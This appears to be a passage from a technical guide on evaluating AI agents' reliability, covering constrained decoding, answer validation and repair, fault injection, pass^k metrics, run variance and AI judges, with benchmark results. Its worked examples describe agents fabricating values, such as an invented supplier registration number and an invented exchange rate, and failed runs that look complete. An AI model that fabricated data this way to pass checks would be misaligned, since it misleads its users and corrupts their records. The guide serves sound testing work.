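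| Answer is correct | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is correct and a program can use it | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output fits the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A program that reads only valid JSON would have lost just one point of usable correct answers, but it would also have received many more wrong answers that it couldn't detect from their format.

The loss was larger when Qwen2.5-1.5B had to fill in a request for a calendar tool. Every output fitted the schema with or without enforcement, but enforcing it reduced the share of correct requests from 91.5% to 48.0%. In nearly all the failures, only the meeting length was wrong, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. A calendar program would have accepted these requests and booked meetings of the wrong length.

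If the proof by Nguyen and colleagues is right, removing invalid tokens can't explain this loss. The outputs already fitted the schema without enforcement, so there was almost nothing invalid to remove. Something else must have differed, such as the prompt's wording or the order and spacing of fields that the decoder allowed. Developers could easily introduce such a difference when they turn on constrained decoding, so they should compare the accuracy of answers before and after.

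Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer, and most of the Qwen results fit this advice. There is less evidence about stronger models, since the largest model in Ray's tests had 3 billion parameters and the largest in the other study had 32 billion.

### Validating and repairing the answer

Constrained decoding doesn't check the content, so the harness still has to check the finished answer:

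1. Restate the format just before the agent writes its answer. The harness should copy it word for word from the original instruction, so that no detail depends on a summary.
2. Validate the answer in code. The code parses it, compares it with the schema and then applies the rules for this task, such as the unit and the file name.
3. Return the exact error. "`total` must be a number, but it is text" is more useful than "Invalid output".
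4. As with retries, allow only a fixed number of repairs, such as two, and then report the failure.
5. Recheck the content after each repair. Values that the error didn't concern should stay the same, and any new value should come from a tool result.

Some evidence suggests that repairs are worthwhile. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed when they fixed a failed tool call or a missed instruction during a run. This is a correlation, and those agents may have been more capable or had easier tasks. Ray points out that retries help with invalid JSON but don't fix a wrong answer in valid JSON, so the content needs its own check.

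A repair can also introduce a new error. In the list of 20 suppliers, supplier 12's registration number was behind a login. Suppose the company's database takes one JSON record per supplier, and its schema requires a registration number of exactly eight digits. The harness allows two repairs:

| Attempt | Record | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | `{"supplier": 12, "registration_number": "login required"` | It doesn't parse. The harness returns "Closing brace missing at the end." |
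| First repair | `{"supplier": 12, "registration_number": "login required"}` | It parses but breaks the schema. The harness returns "`registration_number` must be exactly eight digits." |
| Second repair | `{"supplier": 12, "registration_number": "04718236"}` | It parses and fits the schema, but the number isn't in any tool result. |

The first repair correctly adds only the brace. In the second, the agent invents a number, which the content check rejects. A harness that validated only the format would have saved it to the database, where it would look just like the 17 real numbers. Since the agent has used both repairs, the harness records the number as unknown and reports the problem.

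The schema is partly to blame, because it has no way to record a missing number. Constrained decoding would have made this worse, since the model could have written only eight digits in that field. The company should let the schema accept `null`, JSON's empty value, together with a reason. The agent could then have given an honest answer that passes every check:

`{"supplier": 12, "registration_number": null, "reason": "The page requires a login"}`

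## Testing an agent for these failures

An agent's success rate on ordinary tasks doesn't show what it does when a tool fails. To find out, a team can use fault injection, which means making tools fail on purpose, and run each task several times:

1. Choose 10 to 30 tasks from the agent's real work, each with an end state that code can check. For the sales report, code can test whether the file exists, whether its total is 36,000 euros and whether the agent changed anything else.
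2. Reset the files and databases before every run, and replace live web pages with saved copies.
3. Run each task several times without faults and keep the records. These runs provide a baseline and show which calls the agent normally makes.
4. Add one fault at a known point. For example, a small program between the harness and the tool can return an error the first time the agent asks for exchange rates. Tie the fault to a particular call instead of a step number, because the agent may take a different route each time.
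5. Write down the right response to each fault in advance. Include cases where retrying works, where the agent has to switch tools and where it should give up.
6. Repeat every case the same number of times, such as eight.
7. Score the outcome, fabrication, stopping and cost separately.

For the sales agent, the cases could be:

| Fault | Right response | The run passes if |
|---|---|---|
| None | Finish as usual | The report has the correct total |
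| The exchange-rate page times out once | Retry | The report has the correct total |
| The exchange-rate page stays down, but the central bank's page works | Switch | The report has the correct total and names the source |
| The system denies access to the only sales file | Give up | The answer explains the problem and gives no total |
| The file reader silently drops half the rows, but a row count still works | Notice, then read the file another way | The report has the correct total |

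The cases are only informative together, because an agent that always gives up would pass the denied-access case and one that always retries would pass the time-out. Running all five cases on 20 tasks, with eight repeats each, takes 800 runs. In some runs, the agent will never make the call that was due to fail. The team should report those runs separately, because the agent had nothing to recover from.

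Saved web pages keep the test repeatable. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniACE* that when a live page changes or disappears, the result can look like a mistake by the model. They also found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models, so the team should test the agent in the harness it will use.

### Checking the checks

The code that checks an agent's work also needs testing. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, reviewed every task in their benchmark, Thinkingbox, to make sure its check rejects an agent that does nothing, makes wrong or extra changes, or leaves out required ones. It is easy to forget to check for extra changes, but they appeared in 43.3% of the failed runs the researchers analysed.

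A check can also be too strict. Kapoor and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench with automatic grading and 95.5% after they corrected grading errors by hand. A person should read a sample of failed runs before anyone acts on the score.

The end state alone doesn't cover everything the team needs to know:

| Score | What to record |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the end state passes every check |
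| Fabrication | Whether the final answer states a value the agent didn't validly obtain |
| Stopping | Whether the agent stopped early, gave up correctly, hit a limit or carried on after finishing |
| Cost | Tool calls, tokens, time and money, including those spent on failed runs |

In Thinkingbox, 477 of the 507 tasks check only the database and other lasting changes. An agent that issues the right refund but tells the customer the wrong amount would pass such a task. Testers can add ToolMaze's recovery rate and recovery cost for runs in which the fault occurred.

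### pass^k and pass@k

Suppose the exchange-rate call times out in all eight of the sales agent's runs. The agent retries and files the correct report in six runs, invents a rate in one, and gives up in the other although a retry would have worked. Its success rate is 75%, but a company that needs a correct report every month also wants to know how often the agent succeeds several times in a row.

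That measure is pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. From c successes in n runs, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The eight runs give C(8, 4) = 70 possible sets of four, and C(6, 4) = 15 of those sets contain only successes. The estimate for four successes in a row is therefore 15/70, or about 21%.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

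pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Only two of the eight runs failed, so any four must include a success, and the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Pass@4 suits work where something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a complete set of tests for a program. It is misleading for an agent that sends emails or makes payments, because the failed attempts have consequences too.

For a set of tasks, the team should calculate each measure for every task and then average the results. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly:

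| | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |

The first agent is easier to use, because the team can give it the tasks it always passes and keep the others.

Some studies estimate pass^k as (c/n)^k, which gives 32% in the sales example. This formula's estimates are too high on average, because raising an uncertain success rate to a power exaggerates the effect of lucky results. Li and colleagues chose it because the other formula gives zero whenever c is smaller than k, and so can't distinguish between hard tasks with few successes.

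### One success and repeated success in Thinkingbox

Thinkingbox's tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and staff support at a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated user, follows company policies and changes records in a database. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each task. These are six of them:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
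|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 13.8% |

The last column counts only tasks with 20 successes. For most models it is a few points lower than the paper's own pass^20, which gives partial credit for 19 successes out of 20.

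GPT-5.4 has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but it passed only 128 tasks in every run, while GPT-6 Astra passed 231. Kimi-K3 passed nearly every task at least once but few of them in every run. Some of this variation comes from the simulated user, which words its replies differently each time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that making an agent more capable doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. The paper divides reliability into four separate qualities: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton have stopped adding new models to their leaderboard to work on measuring reliability, and now have a Reliability Dashboard that scores agents on qualities like these.

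The Thinkingbox results partly support that argument. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time, compared with 70 for Claude Opus 4.6, so a more capable model can be far more consistent. But GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 82 every time, fewer than the older GPT-5.4.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models and found that many looked complete. In 80.9%, the agent had changed something and ended with a normal closing message. In 67.2%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error. A team that judges runs by closing messages or successful calls would have accepted many of these failures.

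Tool-use errors made up 79.9% of failures on average across 14 models. In one example, a bank employee asked for an upgrade from read-only to write access. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access to the program, and the agent never recovered.

The 79.9% may include runs that failed for other reasons, because Li and colleagues gave each failed run only one label. They applied their rules in a fixed order, and the first rule looked for a tool error or unsuccessful search that the agent hadn't recovered from. A run with such an error got this label even if the agent had also updated the wrong record. Tool errors were also common, averaging between one and three per run for each model.

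### Noisy and live tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to existing customer-service, everyday-task and search benchmarks while keeping the tasks solvable. Some faults were in the user's messages, such as contradictory instructions, and others were in the tools. Across 24 models, success rates fell by an average of 20.8% relative to runs without faults. On one set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 81% without faults, 72% with faults in the user's messages and 61% with faults in the tools.

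In AgentNoiseBench, failed calls did more damage than incomplete results, whereas ToolMaze found silent failures harder to handle than explicit ones. The two benchmarks use different faults. Those in AgentNoiseBench are unusually harsh because a model generated them under instructions that the researchers had tuned to lower another model's score as much as possible, so the 20.8% figure is not an estimate of the harm from everyday faults.

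Most models did worse when a fault came in the middle of a run than when it came early or late. But in RITE's shopping workflows, wrong values did more harm when they came early. A team should therefore test the same fault at several points in a run.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses live tools instead of adding faults. Its 1,000 tasks run on 36 real MCP servers, with rate limits, temporary errors and results split over several pages. Muse Spark scored highest, at 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.1%. An answer passes if it scores at least 0.75 on a list of required facts, so it can pass with a quarter of them missing.

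Live errors are realistic, but they are less useful for comparing two versions of an agent because nobody controls when they occur. MCP-Atlas is better at showing failures other than those in tool use. Its automated diagnosis attributed 36.7% of failures to tool use and 63.3% to problems such as misunderstanding the task, stopping early or combining the results incorrectly. This seems to contradict Thinkingbox because MCP-Atlas looks for the main cause of each failure, while Thinkingbox checks for tool errors first.

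*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated phone apps that change while the agent is thinking. For example, a friend may reply to a message and suggest another time. One part of the benchmark repeats 160 scenarios with random tool failures, changed tool formats and distractions such as spam emails. The researchers didn't need new answer keys for these versions because the benchmark grades the changes an agent makes, not the steps it takes to make them. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had the best overall score, 42%. That score covers all the skills the benchmark tests, including meeting deadlines, so it doesn't measure recovery from tool failures.

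### How much scores vary between runs

An agent can get very different results each time it runs the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes three runs of an office task worth 28 points. One run scored nothing, another stalled after the first stage, and the third earned 19 points.

Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses, running each setup ten times on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a setup's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a gain of two or three points reported from a single run can be luck.

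The variation remained when the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then phrased its next sentence differently. One run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

The number of repeats a team needs depends on the difference it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, Bjarnason and colleagues' figures follow this formula:

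n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / d)²

Here n is the number of times each agent has to run the whole set of tasks, σ is the standard deviation of its score across runs, and d is the difference to detect. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

Scores on a small test vary much more between runs. If 30 tasks have the same mix of difficulty as those 500, σ rises to 1.5 × √(500/30), or about six points. Detecting a 10-point difference then takes six runs of all 30 tasks for each version of the agent, and detecting a two-point difference takes about 150 runs.

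*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points applies to tasks, models and conditions like those in the study, so a team should measure its own range. Repeating the same tasks can't show whether those tasks are typical. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that rankings can change with the sample of tasks, and that an agent may appear better overall when it is only better at certain tasks.

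### AI judges of why a run failed

People take a long time to read the records of long runs, so researchers often ask a language model why a run failed. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues used a language model this way on HORIZON, a collection of over 3,100 runs with web pages, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The model sorted failures into seven categories, including planning errors and forgotten instructions. Planning and memory problems became more prominent as tasks got longer.

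The researchers measured how well the judge agreed with human labels on 40 runs, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.84, but the human annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.61. People evidently found some failures hard to classify, so matching their labels doesn't prove that the judge found the real cause. Forty runs is also a small sample for seven categories, some of which may have had only a few examples.

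AI judges can be much better at recognising good behaviour than bad. Li and colleagues had two models look for messages in which Thinkingbox's simulated user had made up an important fact or contradicted the record. The models flagged 6.3% of 19,390 messages, and two people reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged ones. Both reviewers accepted all the unflagged messages, but one confirmed only 32 of the flagged ones and the other only 30. A team that checks a judge should therefore sample both flagged and unflagged messages.

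Code is also a safer way to judge whether a run succeeded. On 450 hand-labelled runs from Gaia2, Froger and colleagues found that an AI judge alone agreed with people 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. Their own checker, which uses code for exact values such as a contact's ID and a model only for flexible text, agreed with people 98% of the time. In MCP-Atlas, each model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on which of three AI judges graded it.

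### Results from older or smaller models

A finding can go out of date within one model generation. In MCP-Atlas, stopping early was the main cause of 41.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 36.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The shares fell to 3.6% and 3.8% for their successors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The newer models more often gathered the data and then combined it incorrectly, which accounted for 19.8% and 25.0% of their failures. A stop hook added for the older models would have helped little on these tasks after an upgrade.

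Bjarnason and colleagues' study has a similar limit. It covers three open models, the best of which solved about 64% of the tasks. An agent that solves nearly all the tasks has less room to vary, so its scores may be steadier.

Small models are still useful for testing the test procedure, because they cost little to run and fail often enough to expose a broken check. The team has to run the test on the agent it will use to decide how to configure that agent, and repeat the test after every change of model.

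### What recurs across benchmarks

A failure pattern that appears in many benchmarks is less likely to depend on one model or set of tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues looked for such patterns in 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, covering 19 benchmarks, and sorted the failures into six groups: wrong tool calls, poor planning, decline over long tasks, bad coordination between agents, unsafe actions and faulty measurement.

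An agent that does well when each tool is tested separately, or on short tasks, may still fail at the whole job. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips, GPT-4 often met single requirements, such as the budget, but only 0.6% of its plans met all of them. The best later system, which used outside programs to check its plans, reached about 65%. In one study of web agents, success fell from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came after a long history.

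Adding agents, tools or context didn't reliably help and sometimes made results worse. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs on Princeton's leaderboard. Changes aimed at one known weakness worked better.

Albayaydh and colleagues found the clearest progress in single tool calls, short web tasks and well-specified coding tasks. They describe their paper as a narrative review, so another team might have chosen or grouped the studies differently. Many of its numbers come from models as old as GPT-4 and no longer reflect what agents can do. But SkillHorizon found that models from 2026 still do better on individual steps than on whole tasks.
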